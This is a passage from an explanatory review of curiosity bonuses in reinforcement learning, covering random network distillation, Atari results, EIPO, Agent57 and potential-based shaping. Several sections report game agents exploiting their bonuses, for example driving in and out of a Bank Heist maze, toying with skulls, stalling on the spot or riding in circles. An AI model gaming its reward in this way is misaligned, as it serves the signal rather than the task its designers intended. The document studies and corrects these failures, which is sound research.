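In small grid mazes, Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave the agent an action that replaced about half of its next observation with random numbers. Agents with a plain prediction-error bonus or random network distillation then visited far fewer places. Subtracting the variance left exploration almost unaffected. A bonus for disagreement among several models also worked in these mazes, but it failed in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* when the noise was random photographs. The agents in both games learned from the bonus alone, so those results concern exploration, not success at an assigned task.

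The protection depends on how strongly the training penalizes high variance. In one set of grid-maze runs with a weak penalty, the agent found 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. With a penalty ten times stronger, it found 85 without the television and 5 with it. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a designer who tuned the method without the television would have chosen the setting that took the agent furthest, a distance of 1,092, but the same setting took it only 451 with the television on.

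Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that variance estimates are less reliable in unfamiliar situations, where an exploring agent most needs them. An earlier version of their work, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), also lists bias as a source of prediction error, separate from noise and lack of data. A model too simple to fit a pattern will keep making errors on it, and they designed the subtraction of estimated variance to correct only for noise.

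In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) identify noise by whether a surprise makes sense afterwards. Suppose someone bets that a die will land on six and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but a person who knows the rules can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, and given that roll the loss was certain. A person who doesn't know the rules can't infer this, and could learn something by betting again.

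Their method trains one network to extract a summary of whatever was unpredictable about a completed step. A second network uses the earlier situation, the action and this summary to reconstruct the outcome. The bonus includes the reconstruction error. At the coin-flip screen, the summary would be "heads" or "tails", the reconstruction would be exact, and that error would be zero.

If the summary simply copied the outcome, every reconstruction would be perfect and even a completely new room would produce no bonus. Jarrett and colleagues therefore add a second term that penalizes the summary for depending on the situation or the action. In principle, the summary then contains only the unpredictable part of the outcome, but the method has to learn both networks from limited data. The agent will still get a bonus for watching any noise that the summary leaves out, and if the summary includes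 predictable details, the bonus won't reflect things the agent could learn.

They report that the method handled several kinds of randomness in a grid world and improved exploration in difficult Atari games with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. The Atari result is weaker evidence about televisions than it may seem. Mavor-Parker and colleagues point out that this kind of randomness doesn't depend on the agent's choices, so an agent can't trap itself by seeking it out. Only the grid world included noise that the agent's actions could trigger.

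### Paying for progress

In the table for the room and the screen, Schmidhuber's learning-progress bonus works perfectly, because watching the screen never earns a bonus. But Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

The difficulty arises even with the coin. The table uses expected errors, but a real agent has only observed errors. After 100 flips, the model's prediction is typically about 0.04 away from 0.5, so the observed errors jump between roughly 0.46 and 0.54 depending on how the coin lands. A crude measure that rewarded every drop from one error to the next and ignored the rises would give the screen about 0.02 per flip, some 200 times the room's reward by that point. A useful measure has to average over enough visits to cancel out the luck, and progress in the room may end before the average settles.

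*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) addresses the measurement problem with two networks that together track how fast the model is learning. The experiments covered environments with and without task rewards, and included both noise tied to particular places and noise triggered by the agent's actions. The paper reports that agents explored more efficiently with this method than with bonuses for prediction error or for the dissimilarity of observations.

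Even an accurate measure of progress would miss some learnable patterns. If a pattern takes 50 visits to work out and the model's error stays level until then, the first 49 visits show no more progress than visits to the coin-flip screen. An agent rewarded only for progress would have no incentive to keep going.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) also aims to reward improvement, but its bonus doesn't compare errors over time. The bonus is the current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain once the model has learned all it can. A second network, the critic, makes this estimate for each kind of step. In the example, the estimate would settle at 0.5 for the screen and 0 for the room. The screen would then get no bonus, and the room would keep its full prediction-error bonus of 0.333, 0.083 and 0.010. This bonus fades more slowly than learning progress does, and it would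 continue through a long spell without improvement, provided the critic correctly predicted that the error could eventually fall.

According to Bhaskara and Wang, the critic's task is easier than it sounds, because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict, and it can do that long before the model has finished learning. If the critic's estimate is too high, the agent will neglect a place it could have understood, and if it is too low, the agent will keep receiving a bonus for noise. In a grid world with random elements, their method trained faster and produced a more accurate model than methods based on prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation. They measured how well the agent's model predicted its world, not how well the agent performed a task in it.

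### Novelty that can be learned and doesn't matter

Even with a perfect noise filter, the agent would still get a bonus for learning that the room in the example always shows 1, whether or not its task requires knowing that. In a building with a thousand rooms, each with its own simple pattern, the agent would get a bonus for learning each pattern in turn.

Both problems occur in the game *Bank Heist*, in which the player drives through mazes, robs banks and avoids the police. The banks reappear in random places whenever the car leaves a maze, and an agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module learned to drive in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that subtracting the predicted variance stopped this behavior. But the version of their agent that predicted pixels then learned that the police leave drivers alone if they rob no banks, so it stopped robbing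 banks, which is the point of the game, and explored undisturbed for very long periods. This didn't reduce its reward, because it learned from the bonus alone and received nothing for robbing banks.

Savinov and colleagues tested whether curiosity bonuses interfere with a task that has its own reward. In one level, the agent had a minute to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and rewards were frequent enough that it needed no bonus. Agents without a bonus earned an average of 9.41, while agents with a noise-free bonus for each new square of floor earned 8.97. In videos, the agents with this bonus sometimes ran around excessively and missed some of the objects. In another level, with keys and doors, agents earned a task reward of 22.8 without a bonus, 19.9 with a reachability bonus whose network was trained beforehand, and 22.9 when that network was trained alongside the policy.

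These losses are small, and Savinov and colleagues consider the effect of their own bonus insignificant. But they chose each bonus's weight in one maze and reused it in all the others. The bonus for new floor raised the task reward from 8.6 to 54.3 in the mazes with distant goals, at the same weight that led the agents to miss a few of the good objects.

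## Atari games: where the bonus helps and where it hurts

In the mazes built by Savinov and colleagues, a single curiosity weight helped agents reach distant goals but slightly reduced their performance where rewards were plentiful. Atari games show the same pattern on a larger scale. The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of about sixty games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The agent sees the screen, chooses joystick moves and receives the game's points as its task reward. Some games award points every few seconds, while *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an explorer searches an underground temple full of traps, can require hundreds of actions before the first point. In 2018, an agent with a new bonus beat the average human score on that game. In later tests, bonuses lowered the scores on many other games, and researchers began to build agents that adjust the weight during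 training.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a bonus that needs no model of what happens next. It works as follows:

1. The designers create a *target network* with random parameters and never train it. It converts any screen into a list of numbers. The numbers have no meaning, but the same screen always gives the same list.
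2. A second network, the *predictor*, trains on the screens the agent has visited and learns to output the same lists as the target network.
3. The bonus for a screen is the squared distance between the two networks' lists.

Suppose the target network gives (0.3, −1.2) for the first view of a room and the predictor gives (0.1, −0.7). The bonus is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. After training on many views of the room, the predictor might give (0.29, −1.15), which lowers the bonus to 0.0026. A room the agent has never entered still produces a large error, because neural networks are usually less accurate on inputs unlike their training data.

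A perfect learner would defeat the method because it could work out the target network's parameters and predict its output everywhere, so even new rooms would bring no bonus. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. Its error on unseen images of that digit fell only as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training doesn't generalize well enough to remove the bonus from unfamiliar things.

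The design also solves the problem of the coin-flip screen from the previous section. The predictor only has to match the target network's output for the current picture, not forecast the next flip, and it soon learns to do so because there are only two possible pictures. A television that never repeats a picture can still distract the agent, as in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' mazes, because each picture is new to the predictor.

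Burda and colleagues multiply task rewards by 2 and the bonus by 1, which corresponds to a curiosity weight of λ = 0.5. Before applying these multipliers, they limit each task reward to between −1 and 1. They also divide the bonus by a running estimate of how widely the agent's total bonuses vary, which keeps its scale similar from game to game.

Burda and colleagues estimate the future task reward and the future bonus separately, so that they can treat the end of a game differently for each. The estimate of task reward stops at the end of the game, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose, and repeat this forever. The estimate of the bonus continues into the next game. They compare this to a player who attempts a difficult jump towards a suspected secret room, for whom the only penalty for failing is the tedium of replaying the start.

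The discount factors differ too, at 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus. Designers can restrain curiosity through its discount factor as well as its weight, and raising the bonus's discount factor to 0.999 lowered the scores.

### Scores, skulls and keys

Burda and colleagues compared the new bonus with two alternatives on six games that offer few rewards. Every agent learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts a policy network in small steps. One agent had no bonus. Another had a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, but with features from a random network. The average scores at the end of training were:

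| Game | No bonus | Next-screen prediction error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a large difference in three of the six games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best agents often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. One longer run visited all 24, finished the level once and reached 17,500 points. Even agents that received no task reward consistently found more than half of the rooms.

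The prediction-error agent's score of 400 points is an example of the television problem in an ordinary game. Burda and colleagues saw the trained agent oscillating between two rooms. The games used the sticky actions described earlier, so an agent at the boundary between the rooms couldn't predict whether its next move would take it across.

Once the agents with random network distillation had collected all the task rewards they could get reliably, they often settled into interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior in *Pitfall!*. They suggest that dangerous situations are hard to get into and survive, so the agent's past experience contains few of them and the predictor still makes errors there. It may also contribute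 that the bonus return continues past game over, so dying doesn't cut off later bonuses.

This observation is qualitative, with no counts or measured loss of points. It also isn't evidence of a lasting drive, because the agents were still receiving the bonus. They had no known task reward left to collect, so by playing with the skull they gave up little except the chance to look for rewards elsewhere.

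The bonus failed to encourage the exploration needed to finish the first level, which ends behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. An agent can reach the end only by leaving two easier doors closed, although opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to offset those points, so agents discovered the right strategy only rarely and by accident. They conclude that the bonus is enough for exploring the consequences of short-term choices, but not for plans coordinated over long periods.

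### The same bonuses on sixty games

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the usual test for new bonuses, and researchers often tuned a bonus on that game before trying it on a few others. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) checked whether progress on that game carried over to other games. Published scores were hard to compare because each new bonus came with its own learning algorithm and amount of training. They therefore tested every bonus with the same agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to Q-learning, and the same 200 million frames of training.

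The study tested random network distillation, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and two versions of the pseudo-count bonus that use different models to estimate how familiar a screen is. The main baseline was *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. The study also tested noisy networks, a method that adds adjustable randomness to the network's parameters and uses no bonus.

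On *Montezuma's Revenge*, random network distillation did no better than the two older pseudo-count bonuses. All three averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy, while the Intrinsic Curiosity Module didn't beat the baselines by much. On the six other games that researchers had classified as hard to explore, all the methods performed about equally, except on *Gravitar*, where ε-greedy was clearly better.

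In games with frequent rewards, random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module matched ε-greedy. One of the pseudo-count bonuses lowered the score on every game in a small test set except *Seaquest*. Across all 60 games, each bonus improved a few scores and lowered others by a roughly equal amount. Methods that did better on *Montezuma's Revenge* tended to do worse overall. Only noisy networks, which did poorly on *Montezuma's Revenge*, improved on ε-greedy across the full set.

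The choice of settings could have caused this, because settings tuned on a game that requires so much exploration might make an agent explore too much elsewhere. So Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five other games, *Pong*, *Asterix*, *Seaquest*, *Q\*bert* and *Breakout*. Scores rose on those five but not on other easy games. Extending the training to a billion frames did not help the bonuses on the hard games either.

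The study tests the bonuses in isolation, so it doesn't refute the scores Burda and colleagues reported for their complete agent. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), states that the tests left out other techniques critical to that agent's final performance. The two learning algorithms also differ in how much they need a bonus. On *Venture*, PPO scored 0 without the bonus and 1,859 with it, while Rainbow did about as well with ε-greedy as with any bonus. As in the search for offers, a positive weight helps an agent that would otherwise explore too little, and a better learner may not need it.

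Like Rainbow, PPO does worse on some games with a curiosity bonus. *Reward Propagation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) tested random network distillation with PPO on 20 games, using the same settings for all of them. It reports large gains on hard games such as *Venture* but much lower scores on a range of others.

### The best weight depends on the game

A novelty bonus can hurt an agent that already receives plenty of points. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, explain why with a map that has task rewards along the top and a corridor along the bottom. At the start of training every location is new, so bonuses are spread evenly across the map. The agent can increase the sum of its task reward and bonus just by moving along the corridor, and its training can settle on that route even though the task rewards are not hard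 to find.

In a small version of this map, the agent sees a 5-by-5 patch around itself and earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a goal near the top. Colored dots appear at random places in the bottom corridor at the start of each episode, so the agent keeps getting new views there and the bonus doesn't run out. Agents with random network distillation earned less task reward than agents trained on the task reward alone.

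Two Atari games show the same contrast. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, PPO averaged 0.2 points without the bonus and 2,280 with it. On *James Bond*, it averaged 13,416 without the bonus and 3,972 with it. (Both scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* are lower than those of Burda and colleagues, who trained for five times as long and discounted future points less.)

Designers usually respond by training the agent repeatedly with different values of λ to find a better one. Chen and colleagues tried five values in each of six games, ranging from a bonus much smaller than the task reward to one much larger. The bonus and the task reward were about equal in size when λ was 5 in *Venture* and 388 in *Enduro*. An equal-sized bonus greatly improved the score on *James Bond* and lowered it on *Yars' Revenge*. These effects are hard to predict from the games themselves, since *James Bond* is considered easy to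 explore and the smaller default weight of 1 had badly hurt its score. No single setting worked consistently, and even a good one might be wrong for part of the training, because an agent usually needs to explore more before it has found a source of points than afterwards.

### The task reward as a constraint

The method that Chen and colleagues propose, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the weight while the agent trains. It begins with a requirement that curiosity must not cost the agent any task reward. Let J_task(π) be the expected discounted task reward of a policy π, and let J_sum(π) be the same quantity with the curiosity bonus included. The aim is to

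maximize J_sum(π), subject to J_task(π) = the highest J_task of any policy.

Every policy that meets this condition earns the same task reward, so the bonus can only affect the choice among policies that are equally good at the task. The robot at the front door with its toolbox could take the more interesting of two equally short routes out, but could never tour the unseen rooms first, however large λ was. Caron and colleagues' constrained problem reversed these roles, maximizing task reward subject to a minimum curiosity bonus.

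A standard technique for constrained problems, the *Lagrangian* method, turns the condition into a penalty. It multiplies the shortfall in task reward by a number α, which is never negative, and subtracts the result from the objective. For the curious policy, this amounts to training on the reward

(1 + α) · r_task + r_curiosity.

Dividing the objective by 1 + α doesn't change which policy is best, so the curiosity weight is effectively 1/(1 + α). Chen and colleagues start with α = 0.5, which gives a weight of 0.67. At α = 9, the weight would be 0.1.

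The difficulty is that nobody knows the highest possible task reward in advance. EIPO replaces it with the performance of a second policy, which learns the task without the bonus and improves as training goes on. After a round of training, the method compares the two policies' task rewards and updates α:

new α = old α − β × (task reward of the curious policy − task reward of the task-only policy).

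Here β is a step size. Suppose β is 0.1, the task-only policy earns 10 points and the curious policy earns 7. Then α rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the curiosity weight falls from 0.67 to 0.56. If the curious policy had earned 12, α would have fallen to 0.3 and the weight would have risen to 0.77. (The experiments used a much smaller step, 0.005, and limited the size of each change.)

Running the curious policy and the task-only policy separately would require twice as much play, so in each stage one plays and the other learns from its games. They swap roles when their shared objective stops improving. Learning from another policy's games is reliable only if the two behave similarly, so the training objective discourages large differences between them. The policies also share the part of the network that processes images, and each continues some training on its own reward so that updates to one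 don't damage the other.

This arrangement lets curiosity help with the task early on. While the task-only policy is poor, the curious policy can easily meet the standard and still explore. When it finds points, the task-only policy learns from the same games, which raises the standard.

In the map with the corridor, EIPO earned more task reward than either alternative. Agents trained only on the task came close, but some apparently never found the goal. The multiplier α fell for about the first half million steps, levelled off as the agent discovered the goal, and rose after about a million steps. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift from exploration to exploitation. The early fall is a little puzzling, because the formula lowers α only when the curious policy appears to earn more task reward than the other policy, and neither was earning much yet. Occasional visits to the goal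 or errors in the estimates could explain it.

### Results over 61 games

Chen and colleagues trained each method at least five times on each of 61 Atari games. Their main statistic is the *probability of improvement*, the chance that a run of one method scores higher than a run of another on the same game, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means neither method has an advantage.

Random network distillation with a fixed weight had a 0.49 probability of beating PPO without a bonus (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). This agrees with Taïga and colleagues' finding, which came from a different learning algorithm. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating PPO without a bonus (0.62 to 0.67). It was also more likely than not to beat each of the other methods in the comparison, including a weight that declined on a fixed schedule, which it had a 0.59 probability of beating. Designers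 also use such schedules when training language models.

Average scores from six of the games show how varied the results were:

| Game | No bonus | Fixed weight | Fixed weight, rescaled task reward | Declining weight | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
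| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 140,334 | 137,036 |

In the runs in the fourth column, λ never changed, but Chen and colleagues rescaled the task reward by how much it varied, as Burda and colleagues had done for the bonus. That alone recovered nearly all the points lost with the bonus on *James Bond* and kept the gain on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Much of the harm in that pair of games therefore came from a mismatch in scale between the task reward and the bonus. EIPO and the declining weight both include the same rescaling, so their advantage over rescaling alone, which was large on *Star Gunner*, is the fairer measure of what an adjustable weight adds.

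Chen and colleagues write that their method, EIPO, matches or outperforms PPO in all games, but their average scores don't fully support this. Across the 60 games they list, EIPO scores higher than PPO without a bonus on 44, ties on 4 and scores lower on 12. Some of the shortfalls are trivial, such as 3 points out of 1,336 on *Bank Heist*, but on *Crazy Climber* EIPO scored about 9 per cent lower. On *Gopher*, it did not retain the large gain that the fixed weight had achieved.

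They also checked whether EIPO does better on easy games but worse on hard ones, using 30 games where the bonus had originally helped. After subtracting the score of random play, they divided each method's score by that of PPO without a bonus. EIPO's average ratio was 436, compared with 385 for the fixed weight. But *Montezuma's Revenge* accounts for almost all of both averages, because PPO without a bonus scored only 0.2 on it. The medians are more informative, at 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for the fixed weight. Their confidence intervals overlap, so EIPO may or may not have lost some of the bonus's benefit on these games.

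To test the effect of EIPO's constraint, another comparison used a method that, like EIPO, trained a curious policy and a task-only policy and kept them similar, but didn't require them to earn equal task reward. This method did no better against PPO than the fixed weight with rescaling, and it scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In simulated robot control, where rewards were frequent, EIPO, a fixed weight and no bonus gave similar results.

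EIPO still needs a starting α and a step size. Chen and colleagues used the same values in all 61 games, but they warn that the right ones may depend on the kind of bonus. When they kept those values but replaced random network distillation with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the gains were less consistent. In *Kaboom!*, for example, the screen flashes bright colors when the player dies, so the new bonus rewarded dying. EIPO reduced the damage there. It performed poorly on *Enduro*, where curiosity and the task conflicted more sharply, and they attribute this to EIPO being unable to switch off the bonus completely. The formula has the same limitation, since 1/(1 + α) shrinks as α grows but never reaches zero. They add that no weighting can make up for a bonus that doesn't lead the agent towards anything useful.

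### Agent57 and a menu of weights

Two years before EIPO, researchers at DeepMind had dealt with the problem by training many policies with different weights and choosing among them by score. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the first agent to exceed a standard human benchmark on all 57 games of a widely used Atari set. It builds on an earlier agent, Never Give Up, whose bonus multiplies two measures of novelty. The first compares the current screen with others from the same episode and resets when the episode ends. The second uses random network distillation, fades over the course of training, and can multiply the first by up to five.

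Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, each with its own curiosity weight and discount factor. They range from policies that pursue only the task over a long horizon to very curious ones with a short horizon. Never Give Up divided its play equally among its policies, but Agent57 selects one with a *bandit algorithm*, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. At the start of each episode, the algorithm usually picks the policy with the best recent scores, adjusted to favor policies it has seldom tried. It counts only the last 160 episodes because the policies keep changing as they learn. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which presents a later agent based on Agent57, calls this a non-stationary bandit problem for that reason. Half of the time, the copies of the agent that gather experience choose a policy at random instead.

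The bandit algorithm counts task reward, not novelty, so it chooses a very curious policy more often only if that policy scores well. After training, the algorithm also selects the best policy for the final test, which may have a curiosity weight near zero. Curious policies can therefore supply experience during training without determining how the finished agent behaves.

Badia and colleagues also tested directly whether the bonus changes the best policy. An agent and a coin start at random places in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Stepping on the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps. The best policy for the task alone takes the shortest path to the coin. With the curiosity bonus included, the best policy avoids the coin and visits the other squares, so it earns no task reward. This happened even when the bonus had a small weight. They point out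 that the conflict arises because the coin ends the episode. If play continued afterwards, a curious agent could take the coin immediately and then explore.

In the same test, as Never Give Up's largest bonus weight increased, even its policy with a weight of zero struggled to fetch the coin. The agent used one network to estimate returns for all its policies, and the bonus had become so much larger than the task reward that the network had trouble representing both. Agent57 uses one network for task returns and another for bonus returns, then adds them with the appropriate weight, which made it much more robust. The game *Surround* is similar because trapping the opponent earns a point but returns the player to the start. Never Give Up had played it no better than at random, and separate networks brought the score close to the maximum. Removing the separate networks from the complete agent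 reduced its results by more than 20 per cent on ten difficult games.

The algorithm's choice of curiosity weight varied by game and over time. On *Hero*, it usually selected a very curious policy throughout training. On *James Bond*, *Gravitar*, *Crazy Climber* and *Beam Rider*, it selected curious policies at first and more task-focused ones later. That pattern supports the case for changing the weight during training. However, the weight and the discount factor changed together, so the selections don't show how much each mattered.

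Another comparison suggests that much of Agent57's improvement over Never Give Up came from adjusting the discount factor. Badia and colleagues gave the bandit algorithm to an agent with no curiosity bonus, so the algorithm could choose only among discount factors. That agent beat the human benchmark on 54 games, compared with 51 for Never Give Up, and had higher mean and median scores than Agent57. Agent57's advantage was on the few games where the others failed. It passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion to pass it on the last one, *Skiing*.

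### What it takes to tune the weight

In robotics, designers may know which kinds of novelty are relevant. *CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) applies this knowledge to simulated robots that receive a reward only when they reach a goal. A simulated humanoid's state can contain 376 numbers, and a bonus for variety in all of them may reward an unusual acceleration as much as a new position. The paper's method, constrained intrinsic motivation, rewards novelty in only a few quantities related to the task, such as position on a map. The bonus increases with the distance between the robot's position and the nearest of its other recorded positions. Designers can also limit the bonus to one region or direction.

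CIM adjusts the weight with a Lagrangian multiplier, as EIPO does. When the multiplier is above 1, CIM divides the bonus by it. Otherwise, the bonus keeps its full size. The constraint behind the multiplier changes with the agent's learning progress. Zheng and colleagues report much better performance and faster learning than earlier methods on several tasks of this kind. Their method also uses a more selective bonus, so its success can't be credited to the adaptive weight alone.

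The methods differ in what they use to set the weight and in what designers have to provide:

| Method | What sets the weight | What designers provide |
|---|---|---|
| Search by hand | Final task scores from repeated training | A separate set of training runs for each task |
| Declining weight | Time spent training | A starting weight, a final weight and a schedule |
| EIPO | The gap in task reward between two policies | A starting α, a step size and a bonus that suits them |
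| Agent57 | Recent task scores of 32 policies | A range of weights and discount factors, and billions of frames |
| CIM | A constraint based on learning progress | Knowledge of which quantities matter to the task |

EIPO and Agent57 both need task reward during training to adjust how curious the agent is. Before the agent finds any, EIPO's two policies earn the same amount, so its formula provides no basis for changing α, and all 32 policies have the same score in Agent57's bandit algorithm. The designers' initial choices therefore still determine the agent's curiosity when a sparse task most needs exploration. That period never ended in *Pitfall!*, where EIPO averaged −0.3 and none of the methods it was compared with scored above zero.

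Both methods also rely on the agent being able to fail many times without harm. Agent57 can lose thousands of games while learning that a policy is too curious. A robot tuning its curiosity weight on real equipment would cause damage through failed attempts before it reached an acceptable weight. Outside simulation, the kind of prior knowledge used in CIM may therefore be more useful than a better tuning rule.

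*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) changes the bonus itself by replacing the target network's fixed output with a random sample from a normal distribution. The change is meant to correct inconsistencies in the original bonus and allow a precise analysis of how the bonus shrinks with experience. If designers knew how fast the bonus would fade, they could predict when a given λ would stop affecting the agent's choices. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different situations are independent, but according to the paper, a neural network is likely to give similar distributions for similar situations.

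## Small grid worlds and bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

EIPO and Agent57 limit the harm from a curiosity bonus by adjusting its weight, but neither comes with a proof that the agent will learn the best policy for its task. Other methods change the form of the bonus so that the best policy stays the same at any weight. Researchers have done much of the testing in small grid worlds, where they can work out the best route by hand and check whether an agent takes it.

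### A bonus that cancels out

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a bicycle-riding agent that received extra reward for moving towards its goal. It learned to ride in small circles, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty for riding away.

Ng, Harada and Russell published the remedy in 1999. Designers give each state of the environment a number Φ, called its *potential*, and the agent's bonus for a step is

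F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

A bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designers choose. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot can leave a building by either of two three-step routes. Both routes start in a hall with potential 2 and end outside, where the potential is 0.

| Step | Route A, potentials | Bonus | Discounted bonus | Route B, potentials | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
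|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 to 1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 5 to 4 | −1.4 | −1.26 | 1 to 8 | 6.2 | 5.58 |
| 3 | 4 to 0 | −4 | −3.24 | 8 to 0 | −8 | −6.48 |
| Total | | | −2 | | | −2 |

The totals match because each potential along the way is added once and subtracted once. Only the potential of the hall remains, and the robot can't change where it started. The bonus therefore lowers the value of every action in the hall by the same 2, so the best action doesn't change.

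The original proof covers tasks that never end and tasks that end in one fixed state. If a task can end in several places, the potential of the last state also remains in the sum, so the agent gets more reward by finishing where the potential is high. If "outside" had a potential of 10, either route would gain 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29, over a route ending where the potential is 0. Grzes fixed this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

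Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding a bonus of this kind is equivalent to choosing the learner's starting estimates. Good potentials give the learner a good first guess, and with experience it can correct the early errors that bad potentials cause.

### Why curiosity bonuses don't fit

In the original theorem, each state has one fixed potential, so the same step always earns the same bonus. Visit-count bonuses and random network distillation don't fit this form, because their bonuses depend on more than the current and next states. With a visit-count bonus, the robot might earn 1 the first time it enters a room and 1/2 the second time, even if it takes the same step. With random network distillation, the bonus also depends on a predictor network that is still training.

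Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the theorem to potentials that depend on anything, including the agent's whole history. In an episode of N steps, the bonuses from step t onwards add up to

γ^(N−t) · Φ_N − Φ_t.

The optimal policies stay the same if the expected value of this difference doesn't depend on the action the agent takes at step t. Earlier proofs required that neither term depend on the action, but here both may, as long as the effects cancel.

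This condition led to a conversion called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its curiosity bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts all the earlier bonuses from its reward. Before subtracting a bonus, PBIM multiplies it by 1/γ for every step since the agent received it. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent earns bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on its first two steps and finishes on the third. PBIM then subtracts 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9, or about 1.79. Discounted to the start, that is 1.45, which equals the discounted total of the two bonuses.

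At the front door with a curiosity weight of 3, the robot with the toolbox preferred to enter the unseen room because this raised its total from 10 to 12. Under PBIM, it would earn 3 for entering the room and then 10 − 3.33 for delivering one step later. That total is 3 + 0.9 × 6.67 = 9, which is less than 10, so the robot delivers immediately.

The proof requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent does later. Random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module meet this condition, but empowerment, a bonus for having control over future states, does not. Episodes also have to end, because otherwise the bonuses the agent has collected are never subtracted.

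A bonus that is always subtracted later can help only an agent that hasn't yet learned this. Forbes and colleagues rely on that delay in learning, subtracting the bonus so late that the agent may pursue novelty for a long time, and perhaps find the goal, before it learns that novelty adds nothing to its total reward.

PBIM gives the agent a bonus at nearly every step and takes the bonuses back in one large penalty at the last step, so the agent may learn to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. A normalized version subtracts a running average from each bonus, so that the ordinary steps and the last one both add zero on average.

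### A key, a door and an agent that stalls

DoorKey is an 8-by-8 grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a corner. It earns 1 for reaching the corner and 0 otherwise, and an episode stops after 640 steps. The bonus is α/n, where α is the curiosity weight and n is the number of times the agent has visited its current square in the episode, counted separately with and without the key.

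An agent can collect this bonus by turning left and right on the spot. Forbes and colleagues compare the bonus from stalling with the reward lost by reaching the goal later, and chose three settings at which stalling should be worthwhile rarely, sometimes and often. By their formula, waiting one step loses 1 − γ in reward and gains a bonus of α/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has visited the square. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the loss always exceeds the bonus. With γ = 0.995, the bonus exceeds the loss on squares visited up to twice if α is 0.02, and up to three times if α is 0.025.

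Later that year, in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) generalized the rule for subtracting bonuses from the agent's later rewards. Each bonus must be subtracted exactly once, at any time after the agent receives it, either all at once or in parts. They prove that every potential-based bonus that preserves the optimal policies can take this form. One version subtracts each bonus ten steps after the agent receives it, or at the end of the episode if that comes first.

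The results below give the average number of steps per episode at the end of training, with the training steps needed to converge, in millions, in brackets:

| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 (2.95) | 634.8 (never) | 634.8 (never) |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 (1.46) | 60.5 (2.88) | 62.0 (6.07) |
| Repayment at the end | 37.1 (2.29) | 635.9 (never) | 634.7 (never) |
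| Repayment at the end, normalized | 36.4 (1.67) | 51.8 (1.67) | 51.2 (1.26) |
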